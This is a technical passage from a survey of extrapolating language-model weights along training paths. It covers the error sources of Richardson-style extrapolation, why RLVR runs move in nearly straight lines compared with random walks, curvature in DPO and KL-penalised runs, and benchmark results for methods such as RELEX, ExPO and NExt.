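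Giving each weight its own α would only partly solve this, because the steep directions of a loss usually mix many weights. A later starting checkpoint helps more. Extrapolating to step 200 from steps 50 and 100 (α = 2) leaves an error of −0.14 in the finished direction instead of −0.987, while the slow direction still comes out at 0.812. But it also raises the typical noise, from 2σ when extrapolating from the exact starting model with α = 1 to 3.6σ with two noisy checkpoints and α = 2.

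Curvature, noise and overshoot can all make accuracy rise and then fall as α increases. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline beyond step 900 in their RLVR forecasts to errors in the estimated slope, which a larger α amplifies. That is plausible, but accuracy would follow the same curve if the weights were changing more slowly by then, or had already stopped changing in some directions. Repeating the run with different random seeds could show whether noise is the cause, since noise would push each run's forecast in a different direction, while curvature and overshoot would cause much the same error in every run.

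### Oscillation

If the learning rate is too large for the curvature, a weight jumps across its target at every step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe the simplest case, in which each step subtracts a multiple of the current error. With a multiple between 1 and 2, the weight oscillates around its target while getting closer, and above 2, it moves further away with each step.

With a multiple of 1.8, each step multiplies the error by −0.8. Starting from 1, the error is −0.512 after three steps, 0.410 after four and −0.328 after five. Extrapolating from step 4 through step 5 with α = 1 gives −1.065, which is worse than no training. Extrapolating from step 3 through step 5 gives −0.143, which is better than the −0.210 that training would reach by step 7. The two extrapolations differ only in checkpoint spacing, and a developer who saves every second step would see what looks like smooth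 convergence.

### A wrongly assumed exponent

If a developer uses Richardson's formula with the exponent p but the error really shrinks as 1/k^q, the formula multiplies the error by

1 − (2^q − 1)/(2^p − 1)

Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas derive this factor for the second term of an error expansion, which remains after the formula has cancelled the first. Assuming an exponent of 2 when the true one is 1 leaves two thirds of the error. Assuming 1 when the true exponent is 2 doubles the error and reverses its sign, as in the polygon example. If p is 1 and q is 3, the error becomes six times as large. The smaller α is therefore safer when the exponent is uncertain, because assuming too high an exponent only loses some of the benefit, while assuming too low an exponent can make the result worse than the later checkpoint.

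The exponent may also not exist. Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas simulated charged particles that repel one another while springs pull them toward a centre. The ratios between successive changes settled down as the theory predicts, both with the exact forces and when the software faded the repulsion out smoothly at long range. When it cut the repulsion off abruptly, the ratios followed no pattern, and the extrapolated error estimate became meaningless.

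GRPO's clipping rule also switches abruptly for any single token. Averaging over many tokens may smooth this out, but the rule doesn't guarantee a well-behaved error expansion.

### Changes of speed and direction

A change in the learning rate alters how far the weights move per step, even on a perfectly straight path. If the learning rate alone determines the speed, the correct coefficient is

α = (sum of learning rates from t1 to t') / (sum of learning rates from t0 to t1)

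Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps. The first 500 steps then contain three quarters of the summed learning rate, so predicting step 1,000 from steps 0 and 500 requires α = 1/3. Counting steps instead gives α = 1, which overshoots by two thirds of the displacement between steps 0 and 500. During a warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero, counting steps makes the forecast fall short.

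A straight path does not necessarily lead to a better model, either. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁵, ten times a typical value for RLVR, the weights still moved in nearly straight lines, but accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by roughly 30 per cent.

A change of direction does more harm than a change of speed. It can happen when a developer switches to new data, a new reward or a new stage of training. If the weights turn through an angle φ at the later checkpoint and keep the same speed, the extrapolated model misses the trained one by

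2 sin(φ/2) · α‖Δθ‖

where ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the displacement. At 60 degrees, this equals the distance that the weights travelled after the turn, so extrapolating is no more accurate than stopping at the later checkpoint. At any wider angle it's less accurate. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, which makes the error 1.41 times the distance travelled.

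Even without such a switch, a run's final weights may not be determined early in training. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports experiments that perturb a model during fine-tuning and then check for a loss barrier, which is a rise in the loss along the straight line between the perturbed and unperturbed results. Earlier and larger perturbations led to higher barriers, both in BERT, an older language model, and in modern decoder-only models. For BERT, longer pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. If two runs from almost the same early checkpoint can end in separate regions of low loss, no single forecast from that checkpoint can match both.

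### Leaving the region where the model works

Tao and colleagues, who use the first-order argument to justify EpiCoDe, assume a coefficient much smaller than 1. At larger coefficients, curvature makes the results of weight extrapolation differ more from those of logit extrapolation. Part of this curvature arises because a layer multiplies its weights by its input, and both change during training. Wang and colleagues found the resulting quadratic term negligible during RLVR. But its size relative to the linear term grows in proportion to 1 + α, so a term that is 2 per cent of the linear one at the later checkpoint, where α = 0, would be 20 per cent at α = 9.

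How far a model's weights can move before the model stops working depends heavily on the direction. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to all the weights of several models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed. The researchers call the flat region a basin, and it was wider in larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B on the refusal test, they established with 99 per cent confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight left the score unchanged in over 90 per cent of random directions.

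Across about 7.6 billion weights, noise of that size adds up to a displacement of length 870. The preference training that Zheng and colleagues measured moved a model of similar size by only 0.036. Some ExPO models still got worse at moderate values of α, although judged by length alone, every one should be well inside the basin. Moving the weights in a training direction changes a model's behaviour far more than moving them the same distance in a random direction, so the width of the basin in random directions is a poor guide to the largest safe α.

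Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this directly by moving Qwen2.5-7B along the directions of three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. Along the direction to the model's official long-context version, the basin was about as wide as in random directions. Along the direction learned from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that differs more from the model's original training data, the basin was narrower and had steeper sides. Along the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful answers, the refusal score quickly collapsed, but the other abilities stayed intact. Along the worst direction they could find, every ability collapsed after the smallest movement they tried.

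They also prove a guarantee that holds in any direction, though it applies to a model with random noise added to its weights. If such a model has an average score p (between 0 and 1) under noise σ, then after a displacement of length d its average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. A displacement of 0.003 then guarantees a score of 61 per cent, and one of 0.009 guarantees only 4 per cent. At 0.036 the guarantee is practically zero. The theorem is too cautious to help in choosing α, and the experiments with random noise are too optimistic.

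The collapse is sudden partly because the benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong. A model's confidence can fall for some time before its answers change. When Chen, Wei and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probabilities of answers, the landscape was smooth. Those probabilities may therefore show the damage before accuracy does.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses such a smooth measure of tolerance, the size of perturbation that raises the loss on new text by 0.05 or 0.1, and reports it for 72 pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights. A ratio comparing the margin on each model's correctly predicted tokens with the spread of that margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with tolerance. A developer might therefore be able to estimate a checkpoint's tolerance before moving its weights, although this result again concerns perturbations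 in general, not the direction of a particular training run.

The width also varies between behaviours, so an α that is safe for one behaviour may be too large for another in the same model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) measured the region of weights that supports each of nine behaviours in eight models, then tried 300 random perturbations at each of several noise levels to see whether any improved the behaviour. The search succeeded 17 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the widest regions, and never in the quarter with the narrowest.

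These searches build on *Neural Thickets* (2026), which found that random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 models often improve their scores on a task, especially in larger models. A higher score after extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that the training direction caused the improvement, unless an equally thorough search of random directions of various lengths produces lower scores.

### Why more flexible curves do worse

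To test whether a curve predicts a bending path better than a line does, Wei and colleagues fitted three kinds of function to the first 75 steps of an RLVR run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and used them to predict later checkpoints. The table gives the predicted models' accuracy on MATH, where the original model scored 48.2 per cent. The two noise columns, calculated with the standard least-squares formula, show how much each fit would multiply independent noise in the 75 checkpoints.

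| Target step | α | Noise, line | Noise, cubic | Accuracy, line | Accuracy, cubic | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | × 0.35 | × 2.9 | 67.8% | 66.9% | 67.2% |
| 200 | 1.67 | × 0.9 | × 60 | 70.0% | 17.8% | 69.5% |
| 300 | 3 | × 1.4 | × 260 | 70.1% | 0.2% | 70.5% |
| 400 | 4.33 | × 1.9 | × 680 | 70.9% | 0.2% | 70.5% |
| 500 | 5.67 | × 2.5 | × 1,400 | 71.6% | 0.1% | 72.1% |

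The cubic is only slightly worse than the line at step 100, but by step 300 it produces an unusable model. A cubic has two more adjustable numbers than a line, which let it fit accidental wiggles in the data. These hardly matter inside the fitting window, but beyond it the cubed term dominates and magnifies them enormously.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, worked out how far this problem can be avoided. As a polynomial's degree rises, its error on noiseless data shrinks exponentially, but the effect of noise grows exponentially. The best degree balances the two, and it falls as the data gets noisier. For a function as smooth as 1/(1 + x²) with 75 samples between −1 and 1, their rule gives degree 4 if the noise is 1 per cent of the function's size, and degree 1, a straight line, if it is 30 per cent.

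Every method is also subject to a proven limit. For the same function, extrapolation can work only up to x = 1.41, or α of about 0.21. At x = 1.2, or α = 0.1, an error of one millionth in the samples can grow to roughly 2 per cent, before counting constant factors that make it larger. If the noise is independent, taking more samples reduces the error in proportion to the square root of their number, but it doesn't help if the errors are systematic. RELEX reaches α = 5.67 by assuming that the path is a line, which is a much stronger assumption than smoothness. If the path isn't a line, no general theorem supports extrapolating that far.

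The neural network is also flexible, but it did about as well as the line, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the cubic's failure. The network was ahead at steps 300 and 500 and behind at the other three. The gap was 0.6 points at step 100 and at most half a point elsewhere. A network can fit a curve without growing like a cubic outside the window, but here it took more compute to fit than the line and gave no consistent benefit.

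Chen, Qian and colleagues had more success with a nonlinear method called NExt. They trained a small network on checkpoints from the first 150 steps of an RLVR run. It learned to predict the next 50 steps of movement from the total change so far and the most recent change. They then multiplied the predicted movement by 1.5 and gave the model another 100 steps of ordinary training. On Qwen2.5-7B, this averaged 24.2 per cent over five maths tests. Two linear methods that also used 250 training steps averaged 22.7 and 21.6 per cent, and 400 steps of ordinary training averaged 24.0 per cent.

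NExt also rescales its predicted directions to a fixed length, so they can't blow up as the cubic did, and the final 100 steps can correct some of its prediction errors. It also extrapolates only a short distance. Going 50 steps beyond a 150-step window, multiplied by 1.5, is comparable to an α of about 0.5 at constant velocity. That is not far above 0.33, where even the cubic did little harm.

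## Why reinforcement-learning runs move in nearly straight lines

Extrapolation is simplest under linear drift, where α depends only on the horizon. RLVR runs seem to come closest to linear drift. The evidence that these runs drift steadily is good, but weaker than you might infer from their high R² values, because a path with no steady direction also fits a straight line surprisingly well.

### Fitting a line to every weight

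Wang and colleagues collected checkpoints throughout each run and, for each weight that changed, fitted a straight line to its value against the training step. To test the model's outputs as well, they had the starting model write 64 solutions to each of a set of AIME 2024 problems, then measured the log-probability that every later checkpoint gave to each token of those solutions. Because the text was fixed, any change in log-probability had to come from the model.

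They did this for twelve reinforcement-learning runs and one SFT run. The table shows nine of these, with a random walk for comparison. REINFORCE++ and GSPO are related to GRPO.

| Run | Median R², weights | Weights above 0.7 | Median R², tokens | Tokens above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.845 | 79.4% | 0.831 | 72.0% |
| Same, learning rate ten times higher | 0.835 | 76.2% | 0.783 | 66.0% |
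| Same, SGD instead of AdamW | 0.810 | 73.4% | 0.768 | 63.1% |
| Same, REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 70.7% | 0.758 | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GRPO | 0.774 | 74.2% | 0.743 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO with no SFT first | 0.868 | 82.4% | 0.829 | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO on instruction following | 0.811 | 77.7% | 0.826 | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO | 0.750 | 70.2% | 0.781 | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 0.426 | 25.9% | 0.344 | 21.0% |
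| Random walk with no drift | about 0.43 | about 25% | – | – |

In all twelve reinforcement-learning runs, the median R² was above 0.73 for both weights and tokens. The token probabilities that changed most also tended to change most steadily. "Wait" and "but" became more likely throughout training and "alternatively" became less likely, while the probabilities of tokens inside calculations hardly changed.

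The weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, were an exception and followed much less regular paths. Linearity also broke down near entropy collapse, the point where a model puts almost all its probability on a single token at every step. Wang and colleagues don't know which of the two causes the other. If linearity breaks first, a falling R² could serve as an early warning of collapse.

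### What a random walk scores

A driftless random walk takes each step in a random direction, independent of earlier steps. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1983), Nelson and Kang found that fitting a straight line to such a walk gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the walk is. Each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so a walk that has wandered upward tends to stay up for a while, and a sloped line can fit it. They also warn that the usual tests for a trend are strongly biased toward finding one.

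If every weight in a model followed a random walk, about a quarter of them would still have an R² above 0.7, the threshold that Wang and colleagues use. In their reinforcement-learning runs, 70 to 82 per cent of weights exceed it, far more than random movement alone would produce. We would expect a median R² of 0.8 if a typical weight's steady drift over the whole run were about 1.7 times its typical random movement, which would still be substantial.

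The ratio of drift to random wandering also increases with the length of the run, because drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and wandering only with the square root. Over the first quarter of the same run, the ratio would be half as large and the median R² only about 0.6. Someone who extrapolates from a short early stretch is therefore using a less straight path than the full run's R² suggests.

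The SFT run is almost indistinguishable from a driftless walk by these two measures. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since a weight that rises quickly and then levels off also has a mediocre R². Either way, the run is a poor basis for comparing SFT with RLVR. Wang and colleagues say it used the same base model, but they list Qwen2.5-1.5B in its settings. The run also used different data (GSM8K) and a learning rate of 10⁻³, a thousand times higher than in most of the reinforcement-learning runs. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

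### The GRPO theorem

Wang and colleagues also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed vector while the weights stay close to where they started. Their proof uses a simplified GRPO in which an answer's reward R is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Let p be the model's success rate and σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the reward. Let φ be the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, which is the direction that makes the answer more likely most quickly. The GRPO gradient is then

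g = E[ (R − p)/σ · φ ]

The average of φ over all the answers a model might write is exactly zero, because making some answers more likely must make others less likely. The term with −p therefore vanishes, which leaves

g = (p/σ) · (average of φ over correct answers)

At the starting model, call that average v. It is the direction that raises the probability of the correct answers the model already tends to write. As training moves the weights by δ, the gradient can turn away from v for two reasons: the mix of correct answers changes, and so does φ for each answer. The theorem limits the combined effect:

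‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (‖K‖ + 2κ)‖δ‖/σ + 2CL‖δ‖²/σ

K is the covariance of φ among the starting model's correct answers, which measures how much φ differs from one correct answer to another. κ is an upper bound on how fast φ changes as the weights move, L is the largest possible length of φ, and C is a constant that depends on curvature. As long as the right-hand side is small compared with (p/σ)‖v‖, the updates all point in nearly the same direction.

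The speed is less constant than the direction. The factor p/σ equals √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 20 per cent and 2 at 80 per cent. A run that went from one end of this range to the other would quadruple its speed, so a constant-velocity forecast from its early part would greatly underestimate the later movement, although Wang and colleagues call the range moderate. AdamW reduces the problem because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

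The main assumption is that φ changes little during training, an idealisation known as lazy training. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often meets this assumption, but they don't estimate κ or K for any of their own models, so the theorem doesn't show how far a real run can go before it turns. The proof also leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. Their experiments had no KL penalty but did use clipping.

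The proof also uses one success rate for all prompts, a simplification that probably matters more. Real GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so once the model solves a prompt every time, all its answers get the same score and the prompt stops contributing to the gradient. The average direction should therefore shift from easier prompts to harder ones as training proceeds, and the theorem doesn't cover this change. Wang and colleagues also assume a fixed set of prompts, and they expect a run whose data changes in stages to follow several straight segments instead of one line.

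The theorem also doesn't explain why RLVR should be straighter than other training. The gradient of any smooth objective changes little over a short enough distance, so a similar result holds for SFT with different constants. The theorem concerns the average gradient, so it leaves out the noise that Wang and colleagues consider the key cause of linearity.

### Other causes and the noise experiment

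Wang and colleagues tested and rejected three other explanations, including that AdamW's momentum smooths the path and that earlier SFT puts the model in an unusually flat region. The path stayed straight with plain SGD, although they give the SGD learning rate as 10⁻⁶ in one place and as 0.1 to 1 in another. The Qwen3-8B run started without SFT and had the highest median of all.

The third explanation is that the weights don't move far enough for the path to bend. Wang and colleagues argue against this by citing the run with the higher learning rate and the weights that changed by more than 5 per cent, whose average R² was still above 0.7. The evidence from those weights is weak, since a weight close to zero can change by 5 per cent while hardly moving. Their theorem also depends on the weights staying close to their starting values. The experiments show that the path can stay straight over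 a somewhat longer distance, but not that distance is irrelevant.

Their own explanation is that the reward is crude. RLVR judges a whole answer by its final result, so it penalizes sound steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. Over many answers, these accidents largely cancel. The effect of frequent patterns that usually accompany success remains, they argue, while rare patterns get lost in the noise. With only a few patterns left to reinforce, training keeps moving in the same direction.

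Individual gradients are noisy. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between these gradients and the dominant direction of movement is below 0.03. This doesn't show that there is a steady drift beneath the noise, because a random walk without drift can give a similar value. In such a walk of 1,000 equal steps, the average cosine between one step and the total displacement is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03.

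Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT because the more direct test, removing noise from RLVR by judging every token separately, would take far too much computation. In one version, they randomly reversed the sign of the loss on individual tokens, so that the model learned to avoid some of the tokens it would normally imitate. This raised the median R² from 0.426 to 0.582. In another, they cut each answer at a random point and sometimes reversed the loss's sign for the whole remaining piece, which raised the median to 0.568. As they added more noise, R² rose and then fell.

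Each comparison uses a single SFT setup, so differences in model, data and learning rate don't affect it. But reversing signs also slows learning. If a token's sign flips with probability q, the average loss is the ordinary SFT loss multiplied by 1 − 2q. At q = 0.25, the average gradient at any point has the same direction as the ordinary SFT gradient but half the size. A slower run covers less of a curved path, which by itself makes the path look straighter.

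This would also explain why R² eventually falls. At q = 0.5 the average gradient is zero, so the weights follow a driftless random walk, for which the median R² is about 0.43. The experiment supports the noise explanation but doesn't separate it from the effect of slower learning. A fairer test would compare the noisy run with an ordinary SFT run that had a lower learning rate and made the same progress on the original loss.

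### One direction in a matrix and one direction in a path

Other evidence comes from splitting the weight changes into components. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the change in each weight matrix after reinforcement learning and applied singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, ordered from largest to smallest. They kept only the largest component, scaled it up to the length of the full change and added it to the starting model. On average, the result retained 99.17 per cent of the trained model's reasoning performance.

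That number is less impressive than it sounds because it compares accuracies, not improvements. In the RELEX experiments, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 48.2 per cent on MATH, which is already 67 per cent of the trained model's 71.5. Still, a random walk can't explain the result, and the useful part of the displacement does seem to be concentrated. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent noise, the largest piece contains only about 0.1 per cent of the squared size, and adding it to a model would not improve the model's mathematics.

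SFT and distillation produced displacements ten to a hundred times larger than those from reinforcement learning, and the models needed many more pieces to recover their improvement. Cai and colleagues also varied how much of the largest piece they added. Performance rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 times the length of the full displacement, which suggests that going further in the same direction after a finished run may gain little.

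Cai and colleagues' result describes the shape of a displacement at one moment. The largest piece can change from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the result is compatible with a winding path. They also report that this piece evolves linearly, with an average R² of 0.914, but this R² measures how well the piece's column of numbers predicts a checkpoint's accuracy, not how steadily the piece changes with time. A regression on thousands of numbers can easily fit well when there are only a few checkpoints.

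Wei and colleagues' claim is about the path, because RELEX finds a direction for each tensor (a block of weights) from all its positions in a stretch of training. Models rebuilt from these directions kept nearly all of the accuracy gain on MATH.

A random walk with no drift also has a dominant direction, about as strong as the one in Wei and colleagues' example block. When positions are measured from the starting point, the k-th direction explains 8/(π²(2k − 1)²) of the total variance, or 81, 9 and 3 per cent for the first three. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the related formula 6/(π²k²) for positions measured from the walk's average. They also show that momentum doesn't change these shares in a long walk but increases those of the first few directions in a short one.

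Wei and colleagues' comparison of directions and lengths for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B allows a stricter test. The table lists their measurements beside the values for a random walk with no drift. If the drift were perfectly steady, every measurement would be 1.

| Measurement | RELEX | Driftless walk |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the direction from steps 1–75 and the true displacement at step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
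| The same at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted displacement's length divided by the true length, at step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| The same at step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Cosine between the direction from all 500 steps and the true displacement at step 100 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Highest such cosine | 0.91, near step 400 | 0.96, near step 370 |

The measurements closely match the random walk, even in where the cosine peaks. This run's total movement shows little sign of a steady direction. That seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' results, but they also studied longer runs, where drift has more time to exceed the random movement, and used different models.

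Yet the extrapolated models improved at mathematics, on MATH about as much as with full training, probably because most of the movement hardly affects the answers. At step 100, the leading direction accounted for only about a quarter of the squared length of a typical tensor's displacement, but the model rebuilt from that direction still had most of the accuracy gain. The random part of the movement is spread over so many directions that it has little effect, while a much smaller drift improves the answers.

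Successful prediction is therefore better evidence of drift than a good fit is. But better accuracy shows only that the direction remains useful, not that ordinary training would have followed it. It supports the *same score* claim from the first section but provides little evidence about *same weights*.

### Does the motion really bend?

Chen and colleagues dispute that the motion is linear. They found that the largest piece of each displacement became more dominant early in training, especially with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to them. But straight lines predicted this piece badly in the forecasting test from the previous section, and Chen and colleagues conclude that extrapolation needs a nonlinear model.

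Noise could produce the same result on a path that is straight on average. Suppose a weight's random movement between neighbouring checkpoints has a standard deviation of s. If the weight follows a random walk with no drift, a line fitted to ten checkpoints misses the next five with an average squared error of about 5.5s². Those five vary around their own average by only 0.8s², so the line's R² on them is roughly −6. For that R² to rise above zero, the weight would have to drift by more than about 1.5s between checkpoints. Its path would then be so nearly straight that a line fitted to all fifteen checkpoints would have an R² of about 0.98.

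Most weights in Wang and colleagues' runs are well below that, so they could fail this test even if their paths are straight. The two sets of results are compatible because training has a steady drift that is visible over a long run, and enough noise to hide it over five checkpoints. The nonlinear method NExt provides stronger support for curvature because it outperformed two linear methods, although it also included further training after the prediction.

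### Paths in DPO and RLHF

Nobody appears to have directly measured and published how straight the path is in DPO or in RLHF with a learned reward model. ExPO assumes a line through the weights before and after preference training. Zheng and colleagues tested the quality of models on that line but didn't measure the shape of the path that training took. Wang and colleagues list RLHF as an open question. The runs behind RELEX included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001.

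Theory gives some reason to expect DPO to turn. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse it under the same kind of lazy-training assumption. Each preference pair i has a fixed vector Φ_i, the direction that most quickly widens the gap between its preferred and rejected answers. The displacement after training for a time T is

Δθ(T) = Σ A_i(T) · Φ_i

where A_i adds up the pair's influence so far. At each moment, that influence is 1/(1 + e^m), where m is β times the gap Δ in DPO's loss. Every pair starts at m = 0 with an influence of 0.5. With β = 0.1, a pair whose gap has reached 10 has an influence of 0.27. Pairs that the model learns easily therefore fade, and the difficult ones increasingly determine the direction.

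For example, suppose two pairs have vectors at right angles, with lengths 2 and 1. The weights start moving at 27 degrees from the first vector. By time 10 (with a learning rate of 1), they are moving at 63 degrees, at a tenth of their original speed. A line from the start to that point lies at 50 degrees, so extrapolating along it would be off by 13 degrees and would overestimate the speed. If the pairs never contradict one another, the weights also have no finite limit to extrapolate to, because widening every gap always lowers the loss further.

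The turn may come late. Sasaki and Sato found that the most influential tenth of 1,000 preference pairs accounted for about 11 per cent of the total influence for GPT-2 at first, hardly more than an equal share, and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes through the data. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, influence became concentrated within three passes. DPO runs that make only one pass, like the one behind zephyr-7b-dpo, may therefore stay fairly straight. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a second and third pass made the displacement less useful for extrapolation, although neither paper tests the connection.

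A KL penalty can bend the path too. Near the starting model, the penalty grows with the square of the displacement, and it grows faster in directions that change the answers more. If the reward pushes with a constant force v_j in direction j and the penalty's curvature there is f_j, then after a time t the weights have moved

v_j/(βf_j) · (1 − e^(−βf_j t))

The path first points in the direction of the reward. Movement then stops early in directions with high curvature and continues in the others. Suppose the reward pushes equally in two directions where βf is 0.01 and 0.001. The displacement's angle from the first direction starts at 45 degrees, reaches 56 after 100 units of time and ends at 84. A penalty as weak as RELEX's may have little effect within 500 steps, but a stronger one or a longer run could turn the path noticeably. Mirror ascent avoids this bend in its log-probabilities because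 it adjusts them directly.

Research on model merging offers indirect evidence that the early direction lasts. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that after one epoch of gradient descent, meaning a single step on all the data, the fine-tuning displacement is exactly the negative gradient times the learning rate. After more epochs this is still approximately true, with an error on the order of the learning rate squared. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) found that the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient size, and that merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. But the experiments in *Model Merging* were on vision tasks, and neither paper measures the path of a preference-training run.

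A developer can measure how straight a DPO or RLHF run is with little extra compute, by saving one extra checkpoint halfway through and calculating the cosine between the weight changes in the two halves. With billions of weights, a random walk without drift would give almost exactly zero, and a perfectly straight path would give 1. A run whose weights drifted as much as the typical weight in Wang and colleagues' experiments would give about 0.6.

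## How well predicted checkpoints match trained ones

Several groups have tested extrapolation by fitting a line to the early part of an RLVR run, building the model that the line predicts for a later step, and comparing it with a model trained to that step. They mostly scored the models on mathematics, with some programming and multiple-choice questions, and didn't measure whether people prefer the answers or whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A good result is therefore evidence about accuracy on tests of this kind, but very weak evidence about alignment.

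### A line through two checkpoints

Wang and colleagues ran their extrapolation tests on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and averaged accuracy over 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. When they extrapolated its weights from steps 0 and 300, accuracy rose to a peak near step 900 and then fell, as described earlier.

Beyond about step 900, the predicted model got worse while the trained model kept improving. Ordinary training scored 34.9 per cent after 800 steps and 38.3 per cent after 1,200. The result therefore supports the *same score* claim up to about step 900, but does not support even that claim for longer training.

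The best α also varies a lot between runs. At step 900 the best α is 2, but when Li and colleagues extrapolated from step 100 of their Qwen3-1.7B run, even an α of 1 severely reduced accuracy. An α of 0.2 or less did not lower accuracy at any checkpoint they tried, and it added 2 to 4 points at steps 100 to 200.

Wang and colleagues recommend taking the earlier checkpoint 20 to 30 per cent of the way through the training budget, after the unstable early phase, and using the last available checkpoint as the later one. They give no rule for choosing α and advise tuning it on a validation set for each task.

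### Extrapolated logits

The same team also extrapolated the two models' logits during generation. This raised accuracy over the standard trained model from 41.9 to 44.6 per cent on AIME 2024, from 31.4 to 33.3 on AIME 2025, from 88.0 to 89.0 on MATH-500, and from 17.9 to 19.8 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The average rose by 1.9 points, a relative gain of 4.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues don't state which two checkpoints they used, so α is unknown.

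They suggest that the extrapolated model did better because it continued the healthy early trend and avoided damage from late training, such as overfitting or entropy collapse. If so, it improves on the trained model instead of reproducing it, and the result again supports only the *same score* claim.

The programming result is hard to interpret. In another experiment in the same paper, the model trained the ordinary way scored between 27 and 29 per cent on LiveCodeBench at every stage from 200 to 1,200 steps. The trained model's 17.9 per cent and the extrapolated model's 19.8 per cent are both far below that. Either late training had badly damaged the model's programming ability and extrapolation repaired only a little of the damage, or the two experiments scored the benchmark differently.

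### Alternating training and extrapolation

Errors in a long forecast accumulate, so Wang and colleagues also try many short ones. They train for m steps, measure the average weight change per step, apply that change n more times without computing any gradients, and then resume training. Each extrapolation has α = n/m, and the training after it can correct some of its errors. The table compares this method with ordinary training for the same number of trained steps.

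| Trained steps | Schedule (trained + skipped) | AIME 2024, ordinary → alternating | LiveCodeBench, ordinary → alternating | Average of four tests, ordinary → alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 + 100 | 31.7% → 33.2% | 27.1% → 26.2% | 42.1% → 43.8% |
| 400 | 300 + 600 | 33.9% → 36.7% | 28.1% → 29.1% | 43.5% → 45.6% |
| 800 | 100 + 100 | 34.9% → 39.8% | 28.2% → 29.1% | 44.8% → 46.6% |
| 1,200 | 100 + 100 | 38.3% → 41.2% | 28.6% → 27.6% | 45.9% → 46.8% |

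Alternating gave a better average every time, and 400 trained steps with one large jump nearly matched 1,200 ordinary steps. The gains are in mathematics, while on programming the alternating model was slightly ahead twice and slightly behind twice. The schedule for 400 steps differs from the others, which suggests that the team picked a schedule for each budget. If so, a developer would also need compute to search for one.

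The largest reported reduction in training steps comes from a more aggressive schedule that alternates 20 trained steps with 100 skipped ones. The model trained this way scored above 38 per cent on AIME 2024 after 180 trained steps, while ordinary training took 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. Its nine cycles covered 1,080 steps, trained and skipped, so a skipped step improved the model about as much as a trained one.

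The 100 + 100 schedule needed 900 trained steps to reach 40 per cent. Ordinary training would have taken about 1,440, so the schedule saved only a factor of 1.6, and a skipped step here was worth 0.6 or 0.7 of a trained one. The sixfold saving therefore applies to a model that is still some way short of the 42 per cent that full training reached. These factors are rough. Ordinary training gained less than a point per 100 steps between steps 800 and 1,200, so a one-point error in a score shifts the estimate of when training reached that score by more than 100 steps.

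If the gradients didn't depend on the weights, taking 20 steps and then jumping with α = 5 would lead to exactly the same weights as taking 20 steps at six times the learning rate, because both would move the weights six times as far. Wang and colleagues argue that jumping after every 20 steps differs from raising the learning rate because a higher rate amplifies the noise in every update, which would explain the drop in accuracy in their run at ten times the usual rate. But a jump also amplifies the noise in the 20 steps it extends.

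Any advantage must therefore come from how each update affects the next. With small steps, the model generates its practice answers and computes its gradients using weights close to those from the previous update. The weights move far only when the trajectory is extrapolated. Comparing a sixfold learning rate with a sixfold extrapolation, so that both move at the same speed, would show how much this matters.

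Li and colleagues gained much less from repeated jumps. Their method normally uses the extrapolated model as a teacher, but in one test, after each round of reinforcement learning, they adopted its weights directly. The average maths score rose from 60.0 to 60.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 45.4 to 45.6 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B, with gains on some benchmarks and losses on others. With their usual small α, the jumps may have been too short to save much training.

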